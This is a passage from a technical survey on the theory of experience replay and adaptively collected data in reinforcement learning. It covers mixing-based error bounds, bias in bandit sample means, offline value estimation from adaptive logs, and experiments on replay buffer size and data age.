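The proof uses a technique called *coupling*, which compares the real data with an imaginary record in which the blocks are exactly independent. In the robot example, a new situation arises in any given second with probability 0.1, so the probability that none arises during a gap of 100 seconds is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0027%. If at least one arises, the start of the next block is independent of the previous block. Otherwise, the imaginary record substitutes a fresh random start. With 1,000 blocks, the two records are therefore identical with a probability of at least 97.3%.

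An algorithm produces the same output from identical records, so a bound that holds with 98% probability for independent blocks holds with at least 95.3% probability for the real ones. Gaps of 150 seconds would reduce the loss from 2.7 percentage points to less than 0.02. This calculation shows how much the remaining dependence could lower the stated probability, which the remark that a large buffer makes draws nearly independent does not. The result is only as accurate as the assumed mixing time.

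Coupling does not remove correlation inside a block, so the algorithm processes the data in reverse order. Suppose it processed the data forwards and a person stepped in front of the robot. This outcome would influence the weights and also determine the state used in the next update. The error already in the weights would then be correlated with that update, which can bias the result. In reverse order, the next update uses an earlier state, and the noise from later time steps still averages zero given everything that happened up to that state.

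For tables and an error of at most ε, where ε is no greater than 1, the required number of samples is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}}\max\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2},\ \frac{\tau_{\mathrm{mix}}}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where μ_min is the long-run share of the rarest pair of state and action, and τ_mix is the mixing time. The mixing time does not multiply the term with ε². With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the first term in the brackets is a million, and the second exceeds it only if the mixing time is longer than 100,000 steps. For high accuracy the bound matches the known one for ordinary Q-learning with independent samples of every state and action.

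Agarwal and colleagues also analyse a tabular version that uses the same data in every round. They compare the learned Q-functions with the sequence that the algorithm would produce with exact averages. That sequence does not depend on the data, so the usual bounds for a fixed Q-function apply to it, and the proof shows round by round that the learned Q-functions stay close to it. This solves the problem of reusing data between rounds for tables, but does not extend to neural networks.

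### Gaps without a known mixing time

To choose a gap, an engineer has to know roughly how fast the process mixes. *Multiscale replay* (Nakul, Li and Pananjady, 2026) removes this requirement for a class of problems that includes estimating the value of a fixed policy with a linear function. The buffer again comes from a single Markov chain with one stationary distribution. The algorithm uses samples that are far apart in the buffer in the first epochs and closer together in later epochs.

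They compare this method with two older ones. An algorithm that processes every sample in order has an error term proportional to the mixing time divided by the number of updates. An algorithm that skips enough samples between updates removes the mixing time from that term, as if the data were independent, but uses up more samples per update. With a mixing time of 20 steps and 10,000 samples, the first algorithm makes 10,000 updates and has a term proportional to 20/10,000, while the second makes 500 updates and has a term proportional to 1/500. These ratios are equal, so skipping saves computation but does not extract more information from the data.

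The skipping algorithm runs out of samples too early if the engineer overestimates the mixing time, and typically ends with a larger error if the estimate is too low. Nakul and colleagues obtain a comparable acceleration by shrinking the gaps between samples on a schedule independent of the mixing time. They also prove upper and lower bounds showing that, in the early epochs, the error stays close to that of the same algorithm on i.i.d. data. This makes precise the common claim that replay imitates independent sampling, but the proof applies to spaced samples from one stationary chain, not to uniform draws from a changing buffer.

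### Dependence that fades with time

*Beyond the Independence Assumption* keeps the neural networks and the regression argument of Fan and colleagues but allows correlated samples. It measures dependence with a coefficient called τ, which compares two distributions for the sample k steps ahead, one given everything recorded so far and the other without that knowledge. The distance between them is the least average distance by which one must move probability to turn one into the other. Averaged over possible histories, with the largest value over all starting times, this gives

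$$\tau(k) = \sup_t\ \mathbb{E}\left[W_1\big(\mathcal{L}(X_{t+k}\mid X_1,\dots,X_t),\ \mathcal{L}(X_{t+k})\big)\right]$$

where W₁ is the distance just described and 𝓛 denotes a distribution. The process is exponentially *τ-mixing* if τ(k) is at most a constant times e^(−ck) for some positive c.

Suppose a person is near the robot half the time and the situation again persists each second with probability 0.9. If X is 1 when a person is near and 0 otherwise, then τ(k) is 0.5 × 0.9ᵏ, which falls from 0.45 after one second to 0.17 after ten and 0.0009 after a minute. For independent data, τ(k) is zero at every distance. For bounded data, exponential τ-mixing is a weaker requirement than most classical mixing conditions, so the theorem applies to more processes.

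The paper then shows that a batch also has this property if the sampler keeps the transitions in time order, never picks one twice and chooses positions independently of the data. Two samples ℓ places apart in such a batch were recorded at least ℓ steps apart, so their dependence is no greater than the bound for ℓ steps in the original process. Uniform sampling without replacement meets these conditions once the program sorts the batch by time, and sorting does not affect the update because the average loss is the same in any order.

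Uniform sampling with replacement can pick the same transition twice. The two copies are neighbours in the sorted batch but zero steps apart in time, so the coefficient need not decay. Duplicates are rare in large buffers, although a batch of 128 from 100,000 transitions contains at least one about 8% of the time. This proof requires a bound for every pair of positions, so duplicates are an obstacle to it, but they are a minor source of error in training.

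The result also does not account for how far apart random sampling spreads the transitions. In a sorted batch of 128 drawn from a million transitions, neighbours are typically several thousand steps apart, but the proof uses only the fact that they are at least one step apart. Its bound for random draws is therefore no better than its bound for 128 consecutive transitions. Di Castro Shashua and colleagues' calculation of the remaining covariance shows how much the proof leaves out by ignoring this spacing.

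The paper also proposes a *contiguous block sampler*, which takes runs of consecutive transitions separated by gaps and joins them into one batch. The sampler never repeats a transition and preserves the order, so the same result applies. Shorter blocks and longer gaps make the dependence in the batch decay faster.

### Why the guaranteed error shrinks more slowly

Under these conditions, the error bound decreases as n^(−s/(2s+2d)) instead of n^(−s/(2s+d)), again up to logarithmic factors. For a function with smoothness s = 2 and dimension d = 4, the exponent changes from −1/4 to −1/6. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 0.1 requires a million samples instead of 10,000, and an error of 0.01 requires a trillion instead of 100 million.

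The paper's explanation is that nearby samples contain overlapping information, which reduces the effective sample size. But its own lemma puts the effective sample size for exponentially τ-mixing data at about n/log n. If that were the only loss, we could substitute n/log n for n in the i.i.d. rate, and the requirements would be much lower:

| Error | Independent samples | Samples if only the logarithm were lost | Samples under the τ-mixing bound |
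|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | about 117,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.05 | 160,000 | about 2.3 million | 64 million |
| 0.01 | 100 million | about 2.1 billion | 1 trillion |

The last column even leaves out the additional logarithmic factors in the bound, so the effective sample size explains only part of the difference.

The rest comes from how the proof handles the list of N candidate networks. Let M be log N, which grows roughly with the size of the network. In both analyses the squared approximation error falls as M^(−2s/d), up to logarithms. The terms for sampling error are

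$$\frac{M}{n}\ \text{ for independent data}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{M^2\log n}{n}\ \text{ for } \tau\text{-mixing data}$$

The best network size makes the sampling error about equal to the squared approximation error. With s = 2 and d = 4, the squared approximation error is 1/M, so an error of 0.1, or a squared error of 0.01, requires M = 100. For independent data, the condition is then 100/n = 0.01, so n = 10,000. With M squared and the logarithm ignored, it becomes 10,000/n = 0.01, so n = 1,000,000. Squaring M turns d into 2d in the exponent.

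The square on M comes from a probability inequality. For independent data, the probability that a candidate's average error is off by ε falls roughly as e^(−cnε²), where c depends on the spread of the values. To cover all N candidates, ε has to be about √(M/n). For τ-mixing data, the bound is roughly e^(−c√(n_eff)·ε), where n_eff is the effective sample size. Because ε is not squared in this exponent, it has to be about M/√(n_eff). Later steps of the proof square both values of ε, which gives M/n for independent data and M²/n_eff for τ-mixing data.

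Correlation does not always weaken the inequality in this way. The version of Hoeffding's inequality for Markov chains in the previous section keeps nε² in the exponent and reduces it only by a constant factor, 19 in the robot example. We cannot insert it here, because the fast i.i.d. rate also relies on bounds that become tighter when the variance is small, and τ-mixing covers more processes. But the inequality gives reason to doubt that the whole loss is inherent to correlated data. The results of Agarwal and colleagues also support this doubt, because their bound's dependence on ε does not get worse, although their Q-functions are much simpler.

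*Beyond the Independence Assumption* proves only upper bounds on the error, so it does not show that a million samples are necessary, although the slower rate could be unavoidable for some τ-mixing processes. The i.i.d. lower bound for smooth functions also applies to the τ-mixing case, because independent samples are a special case of τ-mixing ones. In the example with s = 2 and d = 4, the worst-case number of samples the regression needs is therefore between 10,000 and a million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

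### What the theorem still assumes

The analysis requires the noise ξ to be independent of the state and action. In an empty corridor the robot's next state is almost certain, but at a busy doorway the target sometimes includes a large collision penalty. The noise is therefore larger at the doorway, so the condition fails in this example even if the samples are independent of each other.

The theorem for a single regression also treats the previous Q-function as fixed, so it does not account for the reuse of transitions between rounds, even though it allows correlation within a batch. Like Fan and colleagues' paper, this one assumes that training finds the network with the smallest error on the sample.

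Finally, the bound applies to the average error over possible data sets and contains unknown constants, so we cannot use it to compute, from a buffer's contents, an error bound that holds with 95% probability. Like other theorems about training, it also does not bound the collision rate.

### Measurements in three simulated tasks

The paper tests its account of dependence in three standard environments. In CartPole the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, in FrozenLake it crosses a grid without falling into holes, and in LunarLander it lands a small spacecraft. For each task the experimenters trained a DQN agent, then froze its policy and recorded 500 runs without exploration. They also logged the batches of 128 transitions the agent used during training.

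Estimating τ directly would require the distribution of future samples given the entire past, but the experiment uses only one sample of history. For each sample, it finds the 20 most similar ones and compares what followed them k steps later with what followed all the samples. It takes the largest difference, subtracts the value obtained after randomly shuffling the outcomes, and sets negative results to zero. Because this method leaves out the earlier history, the quantity it estimates may be lower than the true coefficient but not higher.

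In all three environments, the runs showed clear dependence at short distances. The dependence decayed fairly quickly in FrozenLake and LunarLander, roughly as the exponential model predicts. In CartPole it decayed much more slowly, and the exponential model was less convincing. In the training batches, the dependence was lower and fell approximately exponentially in all three environments. The batch curves drop abruptly to zero at a distance of 107 only because too few samples remain beyond that point for a comparison with 20 neighbours.

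The paper suggests that the sampler can greatly change the dependence in the regression's data, but the two sets of curves differ in more than the sampler. The runs came from a finished policy without random actions, while the batches came from training, when the policy was still exploring and changing. Occasional random actions could by themselves make CartPole's movements less predictable.

The sampler's settings make this alternative more plausible. The paper reports a = 2 and b = 42. It defines a as the gap and b as the block length, although the sentence reporting the numbers names them in the opposite order. With blocks of 42 and gaps of two, a batch of 128 covers only about 134 consecutive steps. Samples ten places apart in the batch are 10 to 12 steps apart in time, so the sampler alone could hardly explain a much faster decay.

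All the logged batches came from the block sampler, so the experiment did not measure the uniform draws that most replay systems use. Each environment also had only one training run, because the full procedure took several days. The measurements are good evidence that consecutive steps in these tasks are dependent, but they provide little evidence of how much dependence remains in an ordinary replay batch.

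### One behaviour policy throughout

The theory in *Beyond the Independence Assumption* models the buffer as a stretch of a strictly stationary process under one fixed behaviour policy. Agarwal and colleagues also assume one behaviour policy, and Nakul and colleagues assume one Markov chain. Such a process has a single long-run distribution, and old samples are as informative about it as recent ones.

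When the policy changes while the buffer fills, a larger gap between transitions no longer guarantees better data. Two transitions 100,000 steps apart may be almost uncorrelated, but the first may have come from a much older policy. *Beyond the Independence Assumption* identifies this drift as a limitation and suggests that a future proof could bound how much each update changes the distribution, instead of requiring a fixed distribution.

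## Proofs and simulations for data collected by changing policies

The proofs for correlated data in the previous section do not cover a learning robot that changes its behaviour policy in response to its own trips. How much this matters depends on when the policies are chosen. If the robot keeps one behaviour policy and every trip starts afresh, the trajectories are i.i.d., although the steps within each trip are still correlated. If an engineer decides in advance to use a cautious policy for 500 trips and a fast one for the next 500, the trajectories are independent but have two different distributions. If the algorithm picks each policy after seeing the results of earlier trips, the trajectories depend on each other, because a collision on Monday can change Tuesday's route. A training buffer holds this last kind of data, which is called adaptively collected.

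### How adaptive collection biases a plain average

The effect is easiest to see in a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem with a single state in which the learner repeatedly picks one of several actions, or *arms*, and receives a random reward. Suppose the robot has two routes, A and B, and each gets the parcel to the desk on time on half of all trips. The robot tries each route once, then makes a third trip on the route that did better, tossing a coin to choose if they tied. We then average the results on route A, counting 1 for on time and 0 for late.

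| First two trips | Probability | Route of third trip | Expected average on A |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| A on time, B late | 1/4 | A | 0.75 |
| A late, B on time | 1/4 | B | 0 |
| Both on time | 1/4 | A or B | 0.875 |
| Both late | 1/4 | A or B | 0.125 |

The expected average on A is 0.4375, although the true rate is 0.5. If the first trip on A is late, the robot usually doesn't try A again, so the average stays at 0. If the first trip is on time, the robot usually takes A again, and the second result, on average, brings the average back towards 0.5.

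Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give an exact formula for this bias. If N is the number of times the learner picks an arm, μ its true mean and μ̂ its recorded average, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu]-\mu = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu, N)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}$$

In the example, the robot takes route A 1.5 times on average and the covariance is 0.094, which gives a bias of −0.0625. The expected number of on-time trips on A is 0.75, half of 1.5, so the total is unbiased. The bias comes from dividing by a count that depends on the results. If a thousand robots ran the experiment, the on-time rate for all their trips on A pooled together would be close to 0.5.

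Shin and colleagues call a sampling rule *optimistic* if raising one of an arm's results, with everything else unchanged, never makes the learner pick that arm less often. Under such a rule, any given arm's recorded average at a time fixed in advance is either too low on average or unbiased. Many standard exploration rules are optimistic, including the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule and Thompson sampling. UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average, larger for arms with fewer tries, and picks the arm with the highest total. Thompson sampling draws a plausible value for each arm from its current beliefs and picks the highest. In a simulation with three arms, 200 draws and 10,000 repetitions, all three averages were too low under both rules. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, had already proved such a result under stronger conditions.

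Shin and colleagues warn that the earlier paper's title could mislead practitioners, because the result that averages underestimate reward holds only for an arm and a time chosen in advance. If an engineer waits until the three trips are over and reports the average of whichever route did better, the expected value of that average is 0.6875, above the true 0.5. The same trips give an average that is too low for a route chosen in advance, which at least errs on the side of caution, and too high for the winning route. For lil'UCB, an algorithm that searches for the best arm and stops once one is clearly ahead, Shin and colleagues prove that the winner's reported average is always biased upwards.

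Choosing when to stop a test also causes bias. An engineer who ends a test as soon as the average reward rises above a preset threshold will overestimate the reward, even if the robot's policy never changes. Or suppose each trip carries a 10% risk of collision and the test ends at the first collision. The recorded collision rate is then one divided by the number of trips, and its expected value is 25.6%. So an analyst needs to know how the test ended and who picked the policy before deciding whether an average is likely to be too high or too low.

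### Reading outcomes from lists drawn in advance

To analyse such data, Shin and colleagues imagine a table that contains every result of every arm before the experiment begins. Madhow, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Rates for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adaptively Collected Data*, extend this idea to problems with several states. They study trips of H steps with finitely many states and actions, and estimate the value of a target policy from n recorded trips. Their estimator is essentially a simulator built from counts. If n_{h,s,a} is the number of trips on which the robot took action a in state s at step h, the estimated probability of reaching s′ is

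$$\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{n_{h,s,a,s'}}{n_{h,s,a}}$$

where the numerator counts the trips on which s′ followed. The method estimates rewards and starting states from recorded averages in the same way. It then runs the target policy in this estimated world, computing the probability of each state at step 1, step 2 and so on, and adds up the expected rewards:

$$\hat v^{\pi}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s}\hat d_h^{\,\pi}(s)\,\hat r_h^{\,\pi}(s)$$

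For example, suppose that in the estimated world the target policy is at a certain doorway at step 3 on 40% of trips and always goes forward there. If 4 of the 50 recorded forward moves from that doorway at step 3 ended in a collision, going forward there adds 0.4 × 4/50 = 0.032 to the expected number of collisions per trip. The calculation doesn't use the behaviour policies.

The proof uses the fact that the policy affects the next state only through the action. We can picture one long tape for each combination of step, state and action, filled before the first trip with independent draws of the next state. Whenever the robot takes action a in state s at step h, it reads the next entry on the corresponding tape. A log produced this way has exactly the same distribution as a real one. The algorithm that picks the policies controls how far the robot reads each tape but cannot change the entries.

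For any fixed m, the first m entries on a tape are therefore i.i.d. But a log that ends after m entries may not behave like m independent draws, because the robot may have stopped there because of what it read. The proof therefore bounds the error for every possible number of entries at once. If the average of the first m entries is close to its expected value for every m from 1 to n, it is close for the number in the log, whatever rule produced that number.

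Applied to Hoeffding's inequality, this *covering argument* divides the permitted failure probability δ by n:

$$\varepsilon_m=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Suppose the log covers 10,000 trips, including 400 forward moves at the doorway, and δ is 0.05. The margin for the collision rate would be 0.061 if an engineer had fixed the number 400 in advance. Covering all possible counts raises it to 0.12. Also covering 240,000 tapes, enough for 60 steps, 1,000 states and 4 actions, raises it to 0.18. Covering so many tapes adds little to the margin because the margin depends on their number only through a logarithm.

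The averages may still be biased, but the margin is wide enough to cover the bias. In the earlier example of a robot that abandons a corridor after a collision, the count is at most 2, so the margin is greater than 1 and the bound gives no information.

### Error bounds in terms of visit counts

Errors in the estimated world add up along a trip. With rewards between −1 and 1, Madhow and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every deterministic target policy satisfies

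$$|\hat v^{\pi}-v^{\pi}| \lesssim \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a} H\,d_h^{\pi}(s,a)\sqrt{\frac{S}{n_{h,s,a}}}$$

up to constants and logarithms. Here S is the number of states, and d_h^π(s, a) is the true probability that the target policy takes action a in state s at step h. The count matters only where the target policy goes. A log with two records of a rarely used storeroom can still give a good bound for a policy that never enters it.

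The bound holds for all deterministic policies simultaneously, so it also applies to a policy chosen using the same log. In the earlier example of choosing the safest-looking of ten routes, a bound that covers all ten at once remains valid after the choice because its margin already allows for a route looking safer than it is by chance.

A second result applies to one target policy fixed in advance and replaces the factor H√S with the standard deviation of the value of the next state. This bound is much tighter where the next step makes little difference to the rest of the trip, but it has an extra term of order H³S divided by the guaranteed smallest count. For trips of 10 steps with 20 states and a standard deviation of 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, 10,000 records of every combination give a first bound of about 4.5 and a second of 2.1. With a million records of each, the bounds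 are 0.45 and 0.03. The return lies between −10 and 10, so even this small problem needs a lot of data before the guarantee becomes useful. An engineer can't compute the first bound directly from a log because the true visiting probabilities d_h^π are unknown.

Madhow and colleagues recover nearly the best worst-case rate for non-adaptive data by discarding records. They find N, the number of records for the rarest combination in the log, and keep only the first N entries of each combination's tape. They describe the trick as somewhat artificial and use it only for the worst-case results.

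Their proof treats the remaining entries as independent draws once N is known, which is not true in general. Suppose a robot tries a corridor a second time only if the first trip ended without a collision, and has more than two records of everything else. If N is 1, the one remaining entry for the corridor is certain to be a collision. The result still holds if one also applies the covering argument to N, because this again widens the bound only logarithmically. A numerical certificate, however, has to include that widening in its margin.

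### Good exploration on average is not enough

The bounds use the number of visits that actually occurred because an average over possible logs can be misleading. Suppose a lift lets the robot out on the left or right of a hall with equal probability. On either side, the robot can take a ramp or a tunnel. The ramp always gives a reward of 0. The tunnel gives 0 in one building and 1 in another, and the target policy always takes the tunnel.

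The robot takes the ramp on its first trip. If it came out of the lift on the left on that trip, it takes the ramp forever. If it came out on the right, it alternates between ramp and tunnel from then on. Averaged over many repetitions, it takes the tunnel on about a quarter of trips: about an eighth after coming out on the left and about an eighth after coming out on the right. If the policies were fixed in advance and gave the same averages, a log of 1,000 trips would almost certainly contain many tunnel records.

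Here, half of all logs contain none, and those logs are identical in both buildings. No estimate can be less than 1/2 away from both 0 and 1, so in at least one of the buildings, an estimate from such a log is wrong by at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. Since such logs occur half the time, every estimator has an error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/4 in at least one of the buildings. This bound doesn't depend on the number of trips, so collecting more data in the same way doesn't help.

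For the results that need good coverage, Madhow and colleagues therefore assume that, with high probability, every count exceeds a fixed share of n. This is reasonable for an algorithm designed to explore everything, but much less so for one that tries to earn reward while it learns. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) studies logs from such algorithms and notes that their visits gradually concentrate around the optimal policy. If an algorithm tries a poor action on about 10 ln n of its first n trips, a log of 1,000 trips contains about 69 tries of that action, and a log of a million trips contains only about 138. The paper also points out that a harder problem can leave a more informative log, because the algorithm needs longer to tell two actions apart when they are almost equally good.

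### A simulation with shadow data

The bounds limit the size of the error but do not establish whether adaptive collection makes it worse in practice. Madhow and colleagues tested this in a toy problem with two states, two actions and five steps per trip. In each run, they collected 1,000 trips with UCB-VI, an algorithm that estimates a model from counts, adds a bonus for rarely tried actions and then follows the policy that looks best. For comparison, they built a "shadow" data set by recording one fresh trip with each policy from the run. These new trips had no influence on which policies came next. They repeated the procedure 10,000 times.

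The researchers expected UCB-VI to cause a negative bias because it stops visiting a state whose value it badly underestimates. For a poor target policy, the average errors from the adaptive and the shadow data appeared to differ, but both 95% confidence intervals included zero. For the optimal target policy, the two curves swapped places, and the difference may have been noise. The errors were of similar size with both kinds of data. The paper's abstract says adaptive data can change the signed behaviour of the error, but these results are only weak evidence of a negative bias.

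The averages over 10,000 runs are better evidence that any bias was small. Each has a 95% interval of about ±2% of the standard deviation of a single run, so a bias of even a tenth of the typical error would have been easy to see. But UCB-VI keeps returning to neglected actions, and the problem had only 20 combinations of step, state and action. An algorithm that abandons an action after one bad result could produce a much larger bias.

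Shadow data can also be a practical remedy when an engineer controls data collection. The robot runs every policy twice, which doubles the number of trips, and the learning algorithm uses only the first trip of each pair. Given the policies, the second trips are independent, so bounds for policies fixed in advance apply to them if the policies explore enough.

### When ordinary confidence intervals work

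Covering arguments hold for any data-collection rule, so their margins are wide. Recent work on bandits studies when the usual interval, an average plus or minus about two standard errors, remains valid. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025) describes a sufficient condition from 1982 called *stability*. An algorithm is stable if the number of times it picks each arm becomes predictable, meaning that the ratio of this number to some fixed number approaches 1 as the experiment goes on.

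Shin and colleagues' formula helps explain why this works. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so if the count's standard deviation is 5% of its mean, the bias is at most 5% of the standard deviation of the recorded average, which hardly affects the interval. In an unstable algorithm, early luck can determine whether an arm gets a tenth or nine tenths of the trips, and the bias may not become negligible.

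Several versions of UCB are stable, and Thompson sampling is stable if one arm is strictly better than the rest. Without that condition, Thompson sampling needs more randomness in its draws to become stable, according to *Statistical Inference under Adaptive Sampling with LinUCB* (2025). *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) makes it stable by adding a bonus to the mean instead.

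Stability increases *regret*, the reward lost compared with always picking the best arm. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) proves that no stable algorithm can attain the best possible growth rate of regret, which is proportional to the square root of the number of rounds. The paper's own stable algorithms exceed this rate only by a factor that grows as a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds. It also bounds how far their estimates are from a normal distribution after finitely many rounds. A safety claim would need such a bound, because "approximately valid for large samples" doesn't give a specific probability.

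These intervals describe the arms. A robot that keeps learning after deployment has no single policy to evaluate, so an evaluator may instead want to estimate its average reward over the next T rounds as its policy changes. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) constructs confidence intervals for this average when the logged data also come from an adaptive policy. According to the paper, earlier evaluation methods for adaptive logs require the evaluated policy to stay fixed.

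### From tables to neural networks

The tape argument needs repeated visits to the same state. A robot that steers by camera images almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so nearly every tape would have at most one entry, and the bounds would be useless. A neural network avoids this problem by treating similar images alike, but then one record influences the estimates for many states, and we can no longer check the tapes one by one. Another difference is that Madhow and colleagues' estimator computes the value exactly from its counts, whereas deep Q-learning takes many small steps towards targets that its own estimates helped to produce. Their results therefore do not show that a network trained from an adaptive buffer has a small error, or that its errors have no consistent direction.

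*Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* uses a different argument that does cover neural networks. At the start of each round, the algorithm fixes the current Q-function and then collects n new transitions. The error in each new target has an expected value of zero given everything recorded before it, so the errors form a *martingale difference sequence*. They may depend on each other in other ways, but this property is enough to bound the probability that a given network fits the data well by luck.

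For a network with p adjustable weights, the regression error falls roughly as

$$\sqrt{\frac{p\log n}{n}}$$

without any assumption about mixing. Apart from the logarithm, the squared error has the same form as for independent data, whereas the bound for τ-mixing data in the previous section grew with the square of the corresponding measure of network size. Part of the reason is that the new bound measures the error on the distributions from which the robot actually collected that round's data, and these may change from step to step.

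The constants are still large. With γ = 0.99, rewards up to 1, 10,000 weights and a million transitions per round, the formula gives an error of about 740, even though no value in this problem exceeds 100. This takes the logarithm of the number of candidate networks to be p ln n.

A small regression error yields a good policy only if the robot also keeps exploring. The paper's conditions require data collection to visit every region of states and actions with at least a minimum probability, for example by restarting a simulator at random states and choosing some actions at random. Because this minimum never shrinks, in any nontrivial problem the reward lost during collection grows in proportion to the number of transitions. In a simulator this only uses computing time, but a real robot would keep taking actions already known to be bad.

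Replay breaks the argument because when a stored transition is reused in a later round, its outcome is already part of the past, so its target is no longer correct on average given that past. The paper suggests either splitting the data so that each part is used in only one round, or proving that the fitted network would change little if one stored transition were different. Splitting gives up the reuse that made replay attractive, and the paper leaves the second approach to future work.

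## Experiments and bias bounds on learning from old data

None of the proofs so far covers a neural network that trains repeatedly on transitions from its own earlier policies. Experiments can still show how well such a network learns when the age, amount or sampling of the stored data changes.

### The size of the buffer

In *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay*, Zhang and Sutton (2017) questioned the habit of copying DQN's buffer size. They compared buffers of 100 to one million transitions on a grid maze, a simulated moon landing and the game Pong. Their Q-learning agents drew ten transitions at every step.

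In the first maze experiment, the agents stored the Q-function in a table with a separate entry for each state and action. The agent with the smallest buffer learned fastest and performed best, and learning slowed steadily as the buffer grew to 100,000 transitions. Correlation can't explain this, because updating one entry of a table leaves the others unchanged. An agent without a buffer also solved the maze, in about 1,000 episodes.

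Zhang and Sutton blame delay. In a full buffer of m transitions, the probability that a new transition comes up at least once in the next k draws is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^k$$

At ten draws per step, the algorithm has made k = 100 draws after ten steps. The probability that it has drawn a given new transition at least once is then 63% for a buffer of 100 and 0.1% for a buffer of 100,000. The algorithm draws each transition ten times on average before discarding it, whatever the buffer size, but with the larger buffer those draws come much later. If the robot finds a shortcut by chance, a large buffer delays the effect on its route, and therefore on the data it collects next.

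The results were different with a neural network. In the maze, agents with no buffer or a buffer of 100 learned nothing, an agent with a buffer of 10,000 learned quickly, and agents with buffers of 100,000 or more failed to find the best route. In the moon-landing task, a buffer of 1,000 worked best, but the agent without a buffer did almost as well. Zhang and Sutton suggest that a larger buffer makes the data less correlated but also more outdated.

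They also tried replacing one of the ten random draws with the latest transition. This made the agents in the maze much less sensitive to buffer size and helped those with large buffers in the moon landing task, but it did little in Pong. Learning improved even though the batches were further from i.i.d. than uniform draws, since each batch contained a transition that directly followed one in the previous batch.

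Later work also found benefits from favoring recent data. *CUER* (2024) does so in tasks with continuous actions, such as motor forces, while still occasionally sampling older transitions. The method matched or beat uniform sampling, including from smaller buffers of 100,000 and 250,000 transitions, so discarding old data doesn't by itself explain its advantage.

### Separating age from amount

A larger buffer holds more transitions, but it also holds older ones. Fedus and colleagues varied these two properties separately. They measured the age of a transition by the number of updates since its collection. The two properties determine the *replay ratio*, the number of updates per step in the environment:

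$$\text{replay ratio}=\frac{\text{age of the oldest transition}}{\text{number of stored transitions}}$$

Fedus and colleagues trained Rainbow, an extension of DQN, on 14 Atari games with three runs per game. The standard setting has one million transitions and an oldest age of 250,000 updates, so its ratio is 0.25. The table gives the median percentage change in performance from this setting.

| Age of oldest transition | 100,000 stored | 316,000 stored | 1 million stored | 3.16 million stored | 10 million stored |
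|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25,000 updates | −31.9 | 12.4 | 16.9 | not run | not run |
| 250,000 updates | −70.0 | −57.4 | 0 | 13.0 | 18.3 |
| 2.5 million updates | −78.1 | −73.9 | −56.8 | −16.7 | 28.7 |
| 25 million updates | −74.9 | −76.6 | −77.4 | −72.1 | −54.6 |

Performance generally improved with larger buffers at a given age and with fresher data at a given buffer size. The main exception is in the last column, where performance fell from 28.7 to 18.3 when the oldest data became fresher. The drop came from two games with very rare rewards, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where agents that trained only on data from recent policies did not seem to find the rewards.

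These comparisons do not completely isolate the effects of size and age, because every agent made the same number of updates, so agents with a lower replay ratio collected more experience. In the row for 250,000 updates, the agent with the largest buffer collected a hundred times as much experience as the agent with the smallest.

Three settings in the table share the standard ratio of 0.25 and therefore the same amount of experience. Their results are −31.9 with 100,000 stored transitions, 0 with one million and 28.7 with ten million. The agent with the oldest data did best, so for Rainbow the benefit of more varied data outweighed the harm from its age.

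The original DQN improved by only 0.1% from the same increase in buffer size, from one million to ten million transitions. This result also differs from Zhang and Sutton's finding that large buffers do harm. To find out why Rainbow benefits, Fedus and colleagues added its four extra components to DQN one at a time, then removed them from Rainbow one at a time. Only multi-step targets affected whether a larger buffer helped. DQN improved with a larger buffer once it had them, and Rainbow stopped improving without them.

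This is surprising because old policies bias multi-step targets but not one-step targets, as the earlier doorway example showed. Multi-step targets are also noisier because they include several random rewards. A larger buffer may offset some of that noise with more varied data. When the researchers made the games less random, the gains from a larger buffer shrank but did not disappear, so noise explains only part of the effect.

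### How policy movement and slow mixing cause bias

*Policy-gradient* methods directly change the policy's parameters in the direction that most increases the expected return. This direction, the gradient, is an average over the states and actions that the current policy produces. To reuse a transition from an older policy, an algorithm can multiply its contribution by the ratio of the action's probability under the current policy to its probability under the older one. If the robot now turns left at a junction 60% of the time and used to do so 30% of the time, each old left turn there counts double.

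The ratio corrects the mix of actions in each state but not the mix of states. Suppose the old policy spent half its time in the east corridor and the current one rarely enters it. Half the old data still come from that corridor, so the estimated gradient is biased.

Zheng and colleagues bound this bias. Let k be the current iteration, U the set of stored policies, and i the iteration in which policy i collected its data. At each iteration ℓ the algorithm collects n steps and then changes the policy with step size η_ℓ. For any whole number t smaller than every i in the buffer, the size of the bias is at most

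$$\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{i\in U}\left(Z_1 t\sum_{\ell=i-t}^{i}\eta_\ell+Z_2\sum_{\ell=i-t}^{k}\eta_\ell\right)+2M\varphi(nt)$$

Here M is an upper limit on the size of the gradient, and Z₁ and Z₂ are constants that depend on the problem. The function φ measures how far a process under a fixed policy can still be from its long-run distribution after nt steps. It shrinks geometrically, as κ₀κ^(nt) with κ below 1.

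The proof of the bound compares the real robot with an imaginary one whose policy stayed fixed for the t iterations before the data collection. The term with Z₁ covers the difference between the two, and the term with φ covers the imaginary robot's distance from its long-run distribution. The term with Z₂ covers how far the policy has moved from then until now.

Mixing matters because a robot that has just changed its policy is still wherever its earlier policies took it. Suppose each iteration has 16 steps, κ is 0.9 and κ₀ is 1. With t = 2, φ is 0.9³², or about 0.034. If κ is 0.99 instead, t must be 21 for φ to be as small. With a constant step size, the term with Z₁ is proportional to t(t + 1), which rises from 6 to 462.

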